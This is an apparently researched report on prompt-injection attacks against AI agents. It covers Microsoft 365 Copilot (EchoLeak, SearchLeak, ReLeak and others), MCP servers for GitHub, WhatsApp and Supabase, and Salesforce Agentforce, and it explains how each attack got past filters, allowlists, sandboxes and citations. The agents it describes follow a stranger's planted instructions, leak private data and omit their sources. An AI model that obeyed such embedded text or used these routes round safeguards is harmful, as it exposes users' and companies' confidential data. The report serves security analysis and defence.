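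One defense was a set of classifiers meant to stop hostile text before it reached the model, in what Microsoft calls a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA). Aim Labs got past them by wording the email as a message to its human recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot. Any filter would struggle with such an email, because much ordinary office email also tells people to do things. Ravia considers it inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and adds that developers lack good collections of real attacks for training a classifier.

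Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers before the user could click them. But Markdown, the formatting language Copilot uses for its answers, has more than one way to write a link, and Copilot recognised only the usual one. It had the same gap for images, which load automatically, so the attack did not need a click.

The third control was Copilot's content security policy, a set of rules that a website gives the browser, including a list of permitted image sources. Copilot's list consisted mostly of Microsoft's own services, so the browser would have refused an image from the attacker's server. However, some services on the list fetch material from other websites on request. Aim Labs found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Aim Labs then found one in Teams that had no such condition. The browser contacted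 Teams, as the list allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

Teams was a second confused deputy in the same attack, because it was on the browser's allowlist and the attacker used it to reach a server that was not.

Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, which could have alerted an employee to a strange email. The hostile email included an instruction to its reader not to mention it, and Copilot left it out. Naming sources helps employees check answers, but it is a poor security control if an attacker can steer the model that selects the sources.

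The attack also depended on Copilot's search retrieving the email. Aim Labs found a way to make one email match questions on various workplace topics, so the attacker did not have to guess what the employee would ask. Ravia gives no figure for how often this worked. A successful attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation and any files or messages it had retrieved.

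Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first zero-click flaw of its kind in a major AI application. Willison saw it as an extended variant of attacks already known from a dozen products, and Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak* argues that the attack path had been public for almost a year. These views are mostly compatible. The image leak and the theft of email through ChatGPT's Zapier plugin both date from 2023, but the email theft required the user to send ChatGPT to the hostile page, while EchoLeak's victim only had to use Copilot for work. EchoLeak's attacker also had to get past several defences that the industry regarded as good practice.

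In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public sources, Reddy and Gujral (2025) date Microsoft's first repairs to April 2025 and the full one to May, about four months after the report. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. They report that Copilot began to strip embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content, which removes material that EchoLeak used to get data out. Microsoft also reportedly let companies stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. This addresses the cause more directly because it can keep a stranger's instructions away from the model, but the company loses any answer in those contexts that depends on a customer's or supplier's email.

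### "LLM scope violation"

Aim Labs accepted that EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection but thought the label was too broad to guide a defence. It proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for when instructions from an untrusted source make a model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia thought an email from outside a company should not be able to relate to data from inside it.

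Ravia compares the attack to a familiar problem on Unix systems, where some programs run with their owner's privileges instead of those of the person who starts them. An attacker with few privileges can try to use such a program to reach protected files. The language model has the same flaw as Hardy's compiler, so the new term adds little to "confused deputy" as a diagnosis. It is more useful for locating the failure, which occurs when the model uses private data at an outsider's suggestion, before anything has left the company. A defence that worked at that point would not have to account for every way the data could leave.

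Ravia wants a narrower term because of the history of memory errors. "Buffer overflow" describes a large family of bugs in which a program writes past the end of the space set aside for some data. Once programmers had singled out the stack overflow, which affects one region of memory, they could develop a protection for it called the stack canary. The program places a known value next to the data and stops if that value has changed.

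A scope violation can't be confirmed with a yes-or-no check, as a changed canary can, because everything in the context can influence a model's output. If the model uses a budget figure, it is hard to establish whether it did so because of the email or because of the employee's question. The definition of a scope violation also depends on explicit consent, which people seldom give document by document. An employee who asks Copilot to answer a supplier's question about delivery dates wants it to use inside data to answer an outside email. Aim Labs said it had built guardrails that detect scope violations in real time, and it had a commercial interest in the idea that they could be detected.

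Reddy and Gujral suggest a cruder separation that software could enforce. Copilot would answer from internal sources by default and use outside material only when the user asked for it. They argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. They are less confident when they compare defences, rating this separation as insufficient on its own to prevent a zero-click leak and strict limits on what the browser may load as sufficient. They ran no experiments, so both ratings are theoretical.

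### Fonts and memories

In autumn 2025 Johann Rehberger, who had reported the original image leak to Microsoft in 2023, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could now show a preview of a web page inside the chat. Microsoft had removed ordinary images from the preview to prevent a leak, but a web page can also load background pictures and fonts from outside. Copilot's content security policy restricted font sources less tightly than image sources, so a request for a font could carry private data to Rehberger's server.

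The preview was closed by default, so opening it should have required a click from the user, but Copilot opened it by following instructions in the hostile text. In one demonstration, the victim was working on a shared Word document and typed only a greeting to Copilot. Text in the document led Copilot to find a particular email and send its contents through the font request. Similar attacks worked in the online versions of Word and Excel.

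Copilot runs inside many Microsoft applications, and each supplies its own list to the browser, so the same answer can be harmless in one application and leak data in another. Some lists included Microsoft's test environments, and some entries contained what looked like individual employees' user names. Rehberger concluded on Embrace The Red that the lists were not tightly controlled and that nobody should rely on them to stop leaks.

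Rehberger also examined Copilot's long-term memory, which Microsoft had switched on by default for businesses. A hostile document could add false memories or delete real ones. By combining this with the font request, he made Copilot leak passwords that the user typed in later conversations. Microsoft's documentation stated as late as April 2026 that changes to memory did not create entries in the company's audit log. A small "Memory updated" notice in the chat was the only immediate sign of a change.

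Rehberger reported the preview flaw, now CVE-2026-24299, on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft fixed it 140 days later, on 5 March 2026. Microsoft had already fixed the memory attacks in December 2025, which Rehberger thinks it probably did by training the model further and blocking more suspicious content. A related attack on the consumer Copilot had also stopped working when he retried it, because Copilot now blocked his document.

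Rehberger and Aim Labs recommend different main defences. Aim Labs wants to detect when an outsider's text draws on private data. Rehberger argues that Copilot will always have private data and untrusted content in its context, and that outside communication is the only part software can realistically control. He recommends a check like OpenAI's index of public web addresses, but doubted that Microsoft had adopted one. He warns that such a check can still let small amounts of data through.

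### When the attacker's text arrives in a link

The security company Varonis found a series of attacks that began with a link, rather than with text that Copilot retrieved, as EchoLeak did. A web address can contain a question for Copilot, so a person who follows the link sees the answer without typing anything. An attacker can write the question and send the link to a victim.

The first target was Copilot Personal, the consumer product. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes a one-click attack that took personal data from it. Varonis disclosed the attack in early 2026, though sources differ on the month. The copy posted by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, is dated 30 March.

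Varonis then tried the same entry point on the business product and was surprised that it worked, given the extra safeguards that companies supposedly receive. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes an attack on Copilot's Enterprise Search (CVE-2026-42824). Enterprise Search mainly finds emails, meetings and files and does less than the full chat assistant, but this was enough for the attack because an attacker who wants to steal data mostly needs a tool that can find it.

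When the victim clicked the link, Copilot treated the text in the address as instructions and began to search the victim's mailbox. Microsoft's software converted any web page code in a finished answer to plain text so that the browser would not load images from it. But Copilot displays its answers as it writes them, so the browser had already requested the image before this conversion ran. The browser could still load images only from approved sources, but these included Microsoft's Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from addresses that people give it. Bing's servers then contacted the attacker's server, much as Teams had in EchoLeak.

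Varonis demonstrated the attack by stealing an email's subject line, which can be sensitive because services often put login codes there. Varonis argues that the attack could reach anything the victim could search, including salary records and acquisition plans.

EchoLeak's instructions came in an email and SearchLeak's came in a link, so they entered Copilot's input in different places. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, EchoLeak's entered through the record $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$, while SearchLeak's arrived as $p$, the user's own request. Neither keeping outside mail away from Copilot nor marking retrieved text as untrusted would have stopped SearchLeak, which is closer to cross-site request forgery. A plausible repair is to make Copilot wait for the user to approve any text that came from a link, but this would not stop EchoLeak, because there the user did ask the question.

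Varonis advises users to inspect links before clicking, but this link led to a genuine Microsoft site, and few people can judge a long encoded URL. More practically, it advises developers to sanitize an answer before the browser displays any of it and to treat every permitted site that fetches external URLs as a way for data to leak.

Reports disagree about SearchLeak's severity. According to Varonis, Microsoft gave the flaw "a max severity rating of critical". TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* rates it 10 out of 10 and dates the repair to early June. "Critical" is a category in Microsoft's own ratings and does not imply a 10 on the separate numerical scale. Microsoft later rated another Copilot flaw critical with a score of 8.6. TechRadar may have taken "max severity" to mean the maximum score. A 10 would be surprising for an attack that needs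 the victim to click, although the attacker needed no account at the company and could reach a great deal of data.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (August 2026) describes another one-click attack on the consumer product, Copilot Personal (CVE-2026-24301). According to United Nations University, the researchers found it partly by repeatedly asking Copilot why it had blocked a certain action, until its answers revealed how to get around the block. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that the attack combined malicious links with planted memories, and that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers.

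United Nations University, which gives CoSnitch's severity as 8.8, says that the flaw is in the consumer product, Copilot Personal, and that the business version had its own flaws, which Microsoft has since patched. Varonis writes that CoSnitch takes data "from enterprises", which could suggest that it affected the business product. An employee might put company information into a personal assistant, but a flaw in Copilot Personal does not by itself give access to a company's SharePoint.

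### A partial repair after 144 days

Microsoft fixed all of these flaws before or soon after they became public. *Минус половина бюджета за клик* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from August 2026, described another flaw that Microsoft had not fully fixed. A researcher had reported it, in Copilot for Word and SharePoint, on 6 March. The agreed publication date moved back several times, which gave Microsoft 144 days to fix it.

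During that time Microsoft added several protections and moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. It blocked the versions of the attack the researcher had submitted, but a modified version still worked, even with the later GPT-5.6. Antipov writes that there was no general defence against this class of attack as of 28 July.

This secondary account of one researcher's tests omits how often the modified version succeeded, but it shows the limits of blocking only the reported examples. A hostile document is one example of an attack that can be reworded indefinitely, whereas a programmer who learns of a faulty link remover can correct the rule for all links.

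### ReLeak

By then Aim Labs, the team that found EchoLeak, was testing Copilot again. It had become Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click attack chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

All three chains began as EchoLeak had, but they differed in how they got the data out. An attacker emailed an employee, and Copilot retrieved the unopened email while answering an ordinary work question. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Microsoft's injection protections blocked none of them.

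In one of them (CVE-2026-124115), Copilot put private data in the address of an image. The employee's browser loaded the image through Bing, and Microsoft's servers passed the data to the attacker. In *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, Antipov (2026) likens this channel to the one in SearchLeak, which needed at least one click.

Microsoft had repaired SearchLeak in early June, and Cato sent its reports between 29 July and 20 August, so Bing was still relaying data, or doing so again, within about eleven weeks of the repair. Microsoft may have fixed SearchLeak without changing Bing, by changing how Copilot handled text from links or when it cleaned up its answers. Or it may have closed one Bing function while another could do the same job. The news accounts fit either explanation. Either way, ReLeak entered by email, so it would have avoided any repair that dealt only with links. Varonis's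 advice about permitted sites that fetch outside addresses would have covered Bing however the attack entered.

Another chain (CVE-2026-124132) used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Copilot saved a file containing a link with private data in it, and Microsoft's servers sent the data out when they processed the file in the background. In Cato's tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. The browser's lists could not have blocked the request because it came from Microsoft's servers. Reddy and Gujral had rated strict browser limits as enough to prevent a zero-click leak. That was reasonable for EchoLeak, but it did not account for an assistant that writes files.

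The last chain (CVE-2026-78501) exploited the sandbox in which Copilot runs programs. According to Antipov, Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that such environments have no inbound or outbound network traffic. Cato's researchers broke that isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. Earlier the same year, ChatGPT's code environment had also turned out to have a hidden path to the outside. Microsoft rated the Copilot flaw critical, and its numerical score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Agents that companies build with Copilot Studio can use the same code tool, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

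Microsoft closed the sandbox route first, on 17 September. It closed the saved-file route on 11 November and the Bing image route on 15 November, at least 83 and 87 days after Cato reported them. The sandbox flaw may have been easier to repair because it clearly breached a written guarantee, while Bing and the file processor were working as Microsoft intended and other people rely on both.

Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The evidence only partly supports this for the filter. Determined researchers could still get past it in 2026, but a list of successful attacks does not show how many attempts the filter stopped or how much harder it had become to bypass. The evidence is clearer for the routes by which data can leave, because Copilot had gained new abilities since EchoLeak and the researchers used its file writing and its code tool to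 get data out.

Finding such routes has also become easier to automate. Cato's researchers supervised AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Rehberger had used Copilot itself to look for ways a web page could load outside material, and Varonis had learned about CoSnitch's weak point from Copilot's explanations. Microsoft can use the same methods to find flaws before attackers do, but an attacker needs only one route that Microsoft has not closed.

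The table covers the business product only and dates each attack by its publication.

| Attack | Date | Entry | Control that failed | Exit | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Retrieved email | Injection filter, link removal, list of image sources, source citation | Image fetched through Teams | May 2025 |
| Copirate 365 | 2026 | Shared document | Image removal in the preview, list of font sources | Font loaded by the preview | 5 March 2026 |
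| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Clicked link | Late clean-up of answers, list of image sources | Image fetched through Bing | Early June 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | December 2026 | Retrieved email | Injection filter | Image fetched through Bing | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, saved files | December 2026 | Retrieved email | Injection filter | Background processing of a file | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | December 2026 | Retrieved email | Injection filter, network isolation | Direct connection from the sandbox | 17 September 2026 |

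### Whether anyone used these flaws

No criminal is known to have used EchoLeak or ReLeak. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak had affected no customers. For ReLeak, Antipov reports that Cato knew of no victims or real attacks when it published. Faisal writes in one place that Microsoft said no customers were affected, and in another only that Cato knows of none.

The difference matters because a denial from Microsoft would be stronger evidence than one from Cato. In EchoLeak and in ReLeak's Bing route, the employee's browser contacted only Microsoft, and a Microsoft server contacted the attacker. A company watching its own network would have had little reason to suspect a leak, while Microsoft is in a much better position to search its servers' records for such requests. Customers had even less evidence of the memories that Rehberger planted, because the audit log didn't record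 them.

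## The Model Context Protocol: GitHub, Supabase and WhatsApp servers

Microsoft makes Copilot and runs the search, the code tool and the file processor behind it, so it could close all of ReLeak's routes itself. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), one company may write the application, another may train the model, and several more may supply the tools. In 2025, researchers published three demonstration attacks against MCP servers, none of which needed a bug in the server whose authority it used.

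### Hosts, clients and servers

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 for people connecting tools on their own computers. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* calls MCP the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools.

The Model Context Protocol specification defines three kinds of software. A host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. A server is a program that offers tools, such as ones for reading GitHub repositories or sending WhatsApp messages. A client is a part of the host that connects it to a server.

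Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the exchange between client and server. The client asks a server for its list of tools, and each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a definition of the inputs the tool accepts. The model reads these entries to choose a tool, and the server runs it as part of the usual tool-call loop. A server can therefore put text into the model's context through both tool descriptions and results. Results arrive only after the model uses a tool, but descriptions are usually there from the start, even for tools the model never uses.

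A server also needs credentials to act in someone's account. Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol. A server on the user's computer takes credentials from its environment, often a token the user saved in a settings file, while a remote server can use OAuth. In both cases the server acts with the user's credentials, and the service that receives the request can't determine who instigated it, just as Zapier couldn't in 2023.

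### A tool description that changed after approval

A tool's description can contain malicious instructions, an attack that the security company Invariant Labs calls tool poisoning. Willison gives the example of a tool that adds two numbers correctly, but whose description leads the model to read a private file and pass its contents to the tool as an extra input.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025) extended this to an attack across two servers. The user has connected an agent to a WhatsApp server they trust and to a server that belongs to the attacker. The attacker's server offers a fact-of-the-day tool, which the user approves. The next time that server starts, it changes the tool's description to include instructions about how to use WhatsApp. When the user later sends a message through the agent, the agent sends it to the attacker along with the user's chat history.

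The trusted WhatsApp server did all the reading and sending, with the authority of the user's account. The attacker's server only had to supply a tool description, and the model never had to call the tool. Running the attacker's server in a sandbox would therefore not have helped.

The user had two chances to intervene, but neither made the attack apparent. Some hosts showed the tool's description when the user first installed it, but did not tell the user when the description changed. Cursor and Claude Desktop also asked for confirmation before sending the message. However, the recipient appeared only as a phone number, and Cursor's dialog showed only a short greeting at the start of the message unless the user scrolled sideways.

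Invariant Labs did not identify a defect in the WhatsApp server or report any change by the server's maintainers. The hosts are easier to fault because they applied the user's approval of one description to another. They could fix this with ordinary code that stores the approved text and requires new approval if it changes. That would not protect a user who approves a hostile description without reading it.

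It also would not help against a variant that Invariant Labs added two days later, which uses no hostile server. The attacker sends the victim a WhatsApp message, and the agent reads it while listing recent chats and leaks the victim's contacts. The researchers found this attack harder and had to adapt their original text before it worked as a message. They suggest, but did not test, that training may lead models to give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions. They tested the variant only in Cursor.

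A WhatsApp server can also have ordinary bugs. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* describes one that let any program running under the user's account send WhatsApp messages without authentication and read the user's files. The developers fixed the server's code in version 0.2.1. A fix like this would not stop Invariant Labs' attack, because the agent had permission to use the server.

The July 2026 specification still allows a server's list of tools to change. The server should notify clients that have subscribed to such changes, but the user may never see the notice. The specification's general principles also call for the user's consent before a host invokes any tool, but in the two-server attack the harmful tool took effect without the model invoking it.

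### One token for public and private repositories

On 26 May 2025 Invariant Labs published a second demonstration, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, against GitHub's official MCP server. In it, a user has a public repository, where anyone can open an issue, and several private ones. The user asks an agent to look at the open issues, one of which contains instructions from an attacker. The agent follows these instructions, reads the private repositories, and puts what it finds into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository, where everyone can read it.

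The researchers used Claude Desktop with Claude 4 Opus, then very new. The model exposed the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America and a salary, all from an account set up for the demonstration. Invariant Labs reports that many off-the-shelf injection detectors also missed the attack.

The issue's author could write in the public repository but had no access to the private ones. The server acted with the owner's access, which covered both. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* likewise attributes the exposure to the server working on the user's account. Every tool in the attack came from one trusted supplier, so avoiding unknown servers would not have reduced the exposure.

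Invariant Labs concluded that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by changing it. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported that there was "no obvious fix". Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. But the researchers believed many people choose "always allow".

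Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. Software can enforce this rule by comparing the repository named in each tool call with the one in the previous call, so the wording of a hostile issue makes no difference. The rule would have stopped the demonstrated attack. It would also hinder developers whose work spans several repositories, and an attacker could still cause damage inside the permitted repository. The company was offering a product that enforces such rules.

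### What GitHub changed

GitHub has nevertheless made several changes to its server. GitHub (2025) announced in August that the server would block secrets in tool calls that involve public repositories. This protection is now on by default, although users can override a block. It scans for secrets such as passwords, keys and access tokens, so it probably would not have stopped Invariant Labs' pull request, which disclosed a salary and a plan to move abroad.

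In December, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would also remove hidden text from issues and pull requests, such as invisible characters and parts of a web page that a browser doesn't display. A person reading an issue is then more likely to see the same text as the model. The change doesn't remove hostile instructions written in visible text.

The same announcement introduced a lockdown mode that users have to turn on. In public repositories, it shows the agent only text from people with push access, who can change the code. This would have stopped Invariant Labs' attack, because the stranger who opened the issue had no push access. Lockdown mode is the only one of these changes that depends on who wrote the text, so it comes closest to the missing permission. But it hides bug reports from outsiders, and public projects keep issue trackers largely to receive such reports. The agent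 would also still see a stranger's text if a trusted colleague pasted it into a comment.

Users can now also enable individual tools. GitHub presents this mainly as a way to save context space. In its example, a user needs only two tools, one for reading files and one for reading pull requests, but loading the groups that contain them would bring in 27. The smaller set is also safer, because an agent with only those two tools could not have created the pull request that leaked the data.

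Lockdown mode itself contained a confused deputy. The server queries GitHub to check whether an author has push access. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026), when one running server handled several users, it made all of these queries with the credentials of the first user to connect. Later users could receive wrong answers about whose text to trust, or gain access to stored data that only the first user had permission to see, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server*. If the first user's token expired, lockdown protection failed completely.

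This is the confused-deputy flaw in its original form, as at Tymshare. The developers fixed it in version 1.1.2. Each request already included the user's token, so the server only had to use that one.

### A support ticket and a key that skips the row rules

Supabase hosts databases for application developers. Its customers can use row-level security, which attaches rules to a table so that each user can read only certain rows. For example, two shoppers can have their orders in the same table without either seeing the other's.

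*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, July 2025) describes an attack demonstrated by the security firm General Analysis. A customer submits a support ticket containing malicious instructions. A developer then asks Cursor, which is connected to Supabase's MCP server, to list the latest tickets. The agent follows the instructions in the customer's ticket, collecting private data from elsewhere in the database and writing it into the ticket's conversation, where the customer can read it. Willison notes that this one server provided all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

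Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a post by a company that sells access controls, describes the database roles involved. The customer's role could only create their own ticket and messages. The human support staff's role could read and answer tickets but not open sensitive tables. The agent used a key for the `service_role` role, which bypasses all row-level security rules by design. Pomerium calls the result a classic confused deputy and points out that the attack violated no database permission.

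In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), Supabase wrote that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, and disputed the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security. The company said row-level security remained fully enforced, but acknowledged that the server in this case ran with higher privileges. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the database applied its rules correctly to every role, and the agent had a role that the rules exempt.

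Limiting an agent to the permissions its task requires can help even when limiting it to the user's permissions does not. The developer in this case was allowed to access the whole database, so limiting the agent to the developer's permissions would have changed nothing. The support role was enough to answer the developer's question about support tickets. An agent with that role could still have followed the instructions in the hostile ticket and exposed other customers' tickets, but it could not have reached the sensitive tables.

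Supabase had first tried to influence the model by wrapping query results in a warning against following any commands inside them. It checked that the warning worked on weaker models, and also experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. Supabase said these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it".

Supabase also offers a read-only mode that limits what the server can do. Queries run as a database user without write permission, so the database rejects any change. This would have stopped the leak in General Analysis's demonstration, which relied on writing the data to the ticket. Supabase still considers injection the main concern in read-only mode. The agent can read private data, and a tool from another server might be able to send it out.

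Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live records of real customers. An attacker who steals invented records from a test database gains little. According to the same article, many people who build applications with AI work directly on the live database and have no separate copy. They need the advice most, but can't easily follow it without a test database.

By July 2026 Supabase itself was hosting the server. It recommended read-only mode and a restriction to a single project "by default", and its dashboard included both settings in the server address it gave users to copy. The short example in the setup instructions included neither. Without the project setting, the server can reach every project in the organisation.

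### The flaw that the specification calls a confused deputy

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term "confused deputy problem" for a different flaw, one that doesn't depend on a language model. It uses the term "proxy" for an MCP server that gives agents access to another company's service, such as an online calendar.

The proxy uses one fixed OAuth client identity with the calendar company, whichever application is behind a request. Each application registers with the proxy and receives its own identity. When a user first connects, the calendar company asks for consent, then sets a cookie in the user's browser so that it does not have to ask again.

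An attacker can also register an application with the proxy and send the user a link that starts a new connection. If the user clicks it, the calendar company receives a request from the same proxy, finds the cookie from when the user approved a different application, and skips the consent screen. The proxy then sends the authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can use the calendar as that user.

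In symbols (the guidance itself uses none), let $u$ be the user, $p$ the proxy and $c$ the application behind the request. The calendar company keeps a set $A$ of approvals and checks only whether

$$(u, p) \in A$$

Because $c$ does not appear in this condition, approval for one application works for all of them. The remedy is for the proxy to keep its own set $B$ of approved applications for each user, and to forward a request only if

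$$(u, c) \in B$$

The guidance requires the proxy to ask the user for consent before it contacts the calendar company. The proxy's consent page must name the application, list the permissions it requests and show where the code will be sent. That destination must exactly match the registered one. The proxy must not set the cookie that records consent until the user agrees, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the page.

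Some servers accept any token a client gives them and pass it on to the service behind them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids this. A server must accept only tokens issued for it, and must use a separate token for the service behind it. Without this rule, the service might process a request as if the server had already checked it, and the wrong party could be recorded in the service's logs. Someone with a stolen token could also reach the data through the server.

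Programmers can fix this flaw completely because everything they need to check has an exact answer. An application is either on the user's list or not, and an attacker cannot get it past the check by rewording its identity. An equivalent check for the GitHub attack would require a record of who wrote the text that caused a tool call, and the call has no field for that. CaMeL and similar designs try to supply this information.

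Each proxy's developers still have to implement the defence, and a careless user can approve a stranger's application. The July 2026 revision of the specification deprecates the kind of registration the attack relies on, but proxies that still support it remain exposed. The Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that an application identify itself with a document at a web address its maker controls. If the application runs on the user's own computer, the document cannot prove which local program will receive the authorization code, so the specification recommends extra warnings on the consent screen, which leaves part of the check to the user.

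The revision also removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier, called a handle, which the model sends back with the next request. For servers with authentication, the guidance on tools describes a handle as "a name, not a capability", which is the distinction Hardy drew. The server should therefore check on every call that the caller has a right to the basket. This check stops a stranger who guesses the handle, but not one who steers the user's own agent, because the agent is a legitimate caller.

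### Who is responsible in 2026

The specification states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and leaves enforcement to the developers of hosts and servers. By its own convention, a word like "must" is a formal requirement only when written in capital letters, as it is in the rules about tokens and proxies. The principle that hosts must obtain consent before every tool call is written in lowercase, so it is not a formal requirement, and the guidance on tools only recommends that a person be able to refuse a call.

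The table also includes advice from the instructions for GitHub's server (GitHub, 2026) and from *Model context protocol (MCP)* in Supabase's documentation.

| Who has to act | What they should do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Server developer | Accept only tokens issued for the server, and never pass them on | MCP requirement |
| Proxy developer | Obtain consent for each application that registers | MCP requirement |
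| Server developer | Control access and sanitise what tools return | MCP requirement |
| Client developer | Distrust a tool's safety labels unless the server is trusted | MCP requirement |
| Client developer | Show users the inputs to a tool call, and ask before sensitive operations | MCP recommendation |
| GitHub user | Give each token the fewest permissions, and use separate tokens for separate projects | GitHub's advice |
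| Supabase developer | Keep the server away from production data, and don't give it to customers | Supabase's advice |

Servers can only partly meet the written requirement to sanitise results. GitHub can delete invisible characters, but no server can detect every hostile sentence.

GitHub's advice would have worked against Invariant Labs' attack, since a token for the public repository alone could not have given access to the private ones. But following it requires users to know in advance what an agent will need and to manage several tokens. GitHub tells them to enable the permissions they "feel comfortable granting", which is hard to judge for someone who has not heard of these attacks.

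MCP's security guidance for OAuth recommends starting with few permissions and requesting more when a task needs them. But if a server does not specify which permissions to request, the client should request every permission the server lists, according to the same guidance. How many permissions a user grants can therefore depend on how carefully the server's developer wrote the list, and the guidance includes listing every possible permission among common mistakes.

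Responsibility for the risks of combining servers is harder to assign. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) wrote that the risk is a property of the whole session, since users routinely combine tools from several servers. They hope labels can help. A server can already label a tool as read-only, destructive, or able to interact with the outside world, and a host could use these labels to block dangerous combinations. Unlabeled tools get worst-case labels by default, but many servers omit labels and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

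A hostile server can also mislabel its tools. The maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out. In March, no MCP client displayed the labels when it asked users for approval, and most treated any server the user had installed as trusted.

GitHub and OpenAI have jointly proposed labels for trust and sensitivity. In July, the Model Context Protocol project still listed as an open question whether a tool's results should have labels as well as the tool itself. In the GitHub case, a single label on the tool could not distinguish an issue written by the repository's owner from one written by a stranger, because the same tool can return both.

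SecurityWeek reported that the July revision moves critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and operators, and that companies have twelve months to prepare. According to Forkast, the US National Security Agency and the Department of Defense warned in 2026 that adoption of MCP had far outpaced its safeguards.

Measurements of how people configure their servers are scarce. According to the maintainers' March post, about 17 per cent of users enable the read-only mode of GitHub's server. That mode would have prevented the leaking pull request. Some of the other users presumably need an agent that can write, and some may have restricted their tokens instead, so the figure does not show how many remain vulnerable to the attack.

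## Business agents: Salesforce, Copilot Studio, ServiceNow and the Binance theft

MCP users choose which servers to connect, but employees who use an agent their company built usually have no such choice, and may not know which records it reads or which tools it can call. Many of these agents also have to read text from customers and strangers, because the company built them to handle it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers steered several of these agents by entering text in web forms.

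### Three leaks through the same kind of form

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to store customers' contact details and track potential sales. Agentforce is its platform for agents that work with those records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature saves whatever a visitor types into a form on a company's website in the CRM as a lead, or possible customer. People who submit leads this way include website visitors and conference attendees, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users.

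In 2025 the security company Noma Security found that an attacker could make Agentforce leak a customer company's data by submitting a lead that contained instructions. The instructions stay in the database until an employee asks the agent about that lead. The agent then reads them along with the employee's question, looks up sensitive information about leads and sends it out through an image address, the channel Rehberger had reported in ChatGPT two years earlier. Noma called the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it on 28 July, according to The Hacker News (2025). Its severity score was 9.4 out of 10.

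Agentforce's content security policy should have stopped the image from loading, but it still allowed a domain whose registration had expired, so an attacker could take the domain over. An allowlist records domain names, so it stays the same when a domain gets a new owner. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the permitted site belonged to Microsoft and relayed the data to someone else.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce secured the domain again and began enforcing a control called Trusted URLs. From 8 September 2025, Agentforce could send output only to web addresses on an approved list. Both repairs restricted where output could go. They did not address the model's permissive behaviour or its inability to tell data from instructions, which Noma had also blamed, and a stranger could still put text in front of the agent by filling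 in a form.

Capsule Security, another security company, used the same kind of entry in a finding it called PipeLeak. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a public lead form that accepted any text without a login. Agentforce treated instructions in the form as trusted and sent lead data out by email. Capsule found no limit on how much data could leave, and the employee who had started the agent saw no sign that data was leaving.

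A list of trusted web addresses does little about email, because the agent sends the message through its own mail tool and no browser has to load anything. According to Claw Times, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents would by default ask a person to confirm actions involving email. Confirmation protects against more attacks than blocking one hostile form would, because it applies however the attacker words the text. But it relies on the employee noticing that something is wrong with the message.

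A third finding, SalesBleed, confirms that the form still let attackers in after the ForcedLeak repair, because this attack had to get past Trusted URLs. Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for agents, published it on 24 September 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the attack again began with a Web-to-Lead submission. The agent read the record during routine work and looked up company names and deal sizes.

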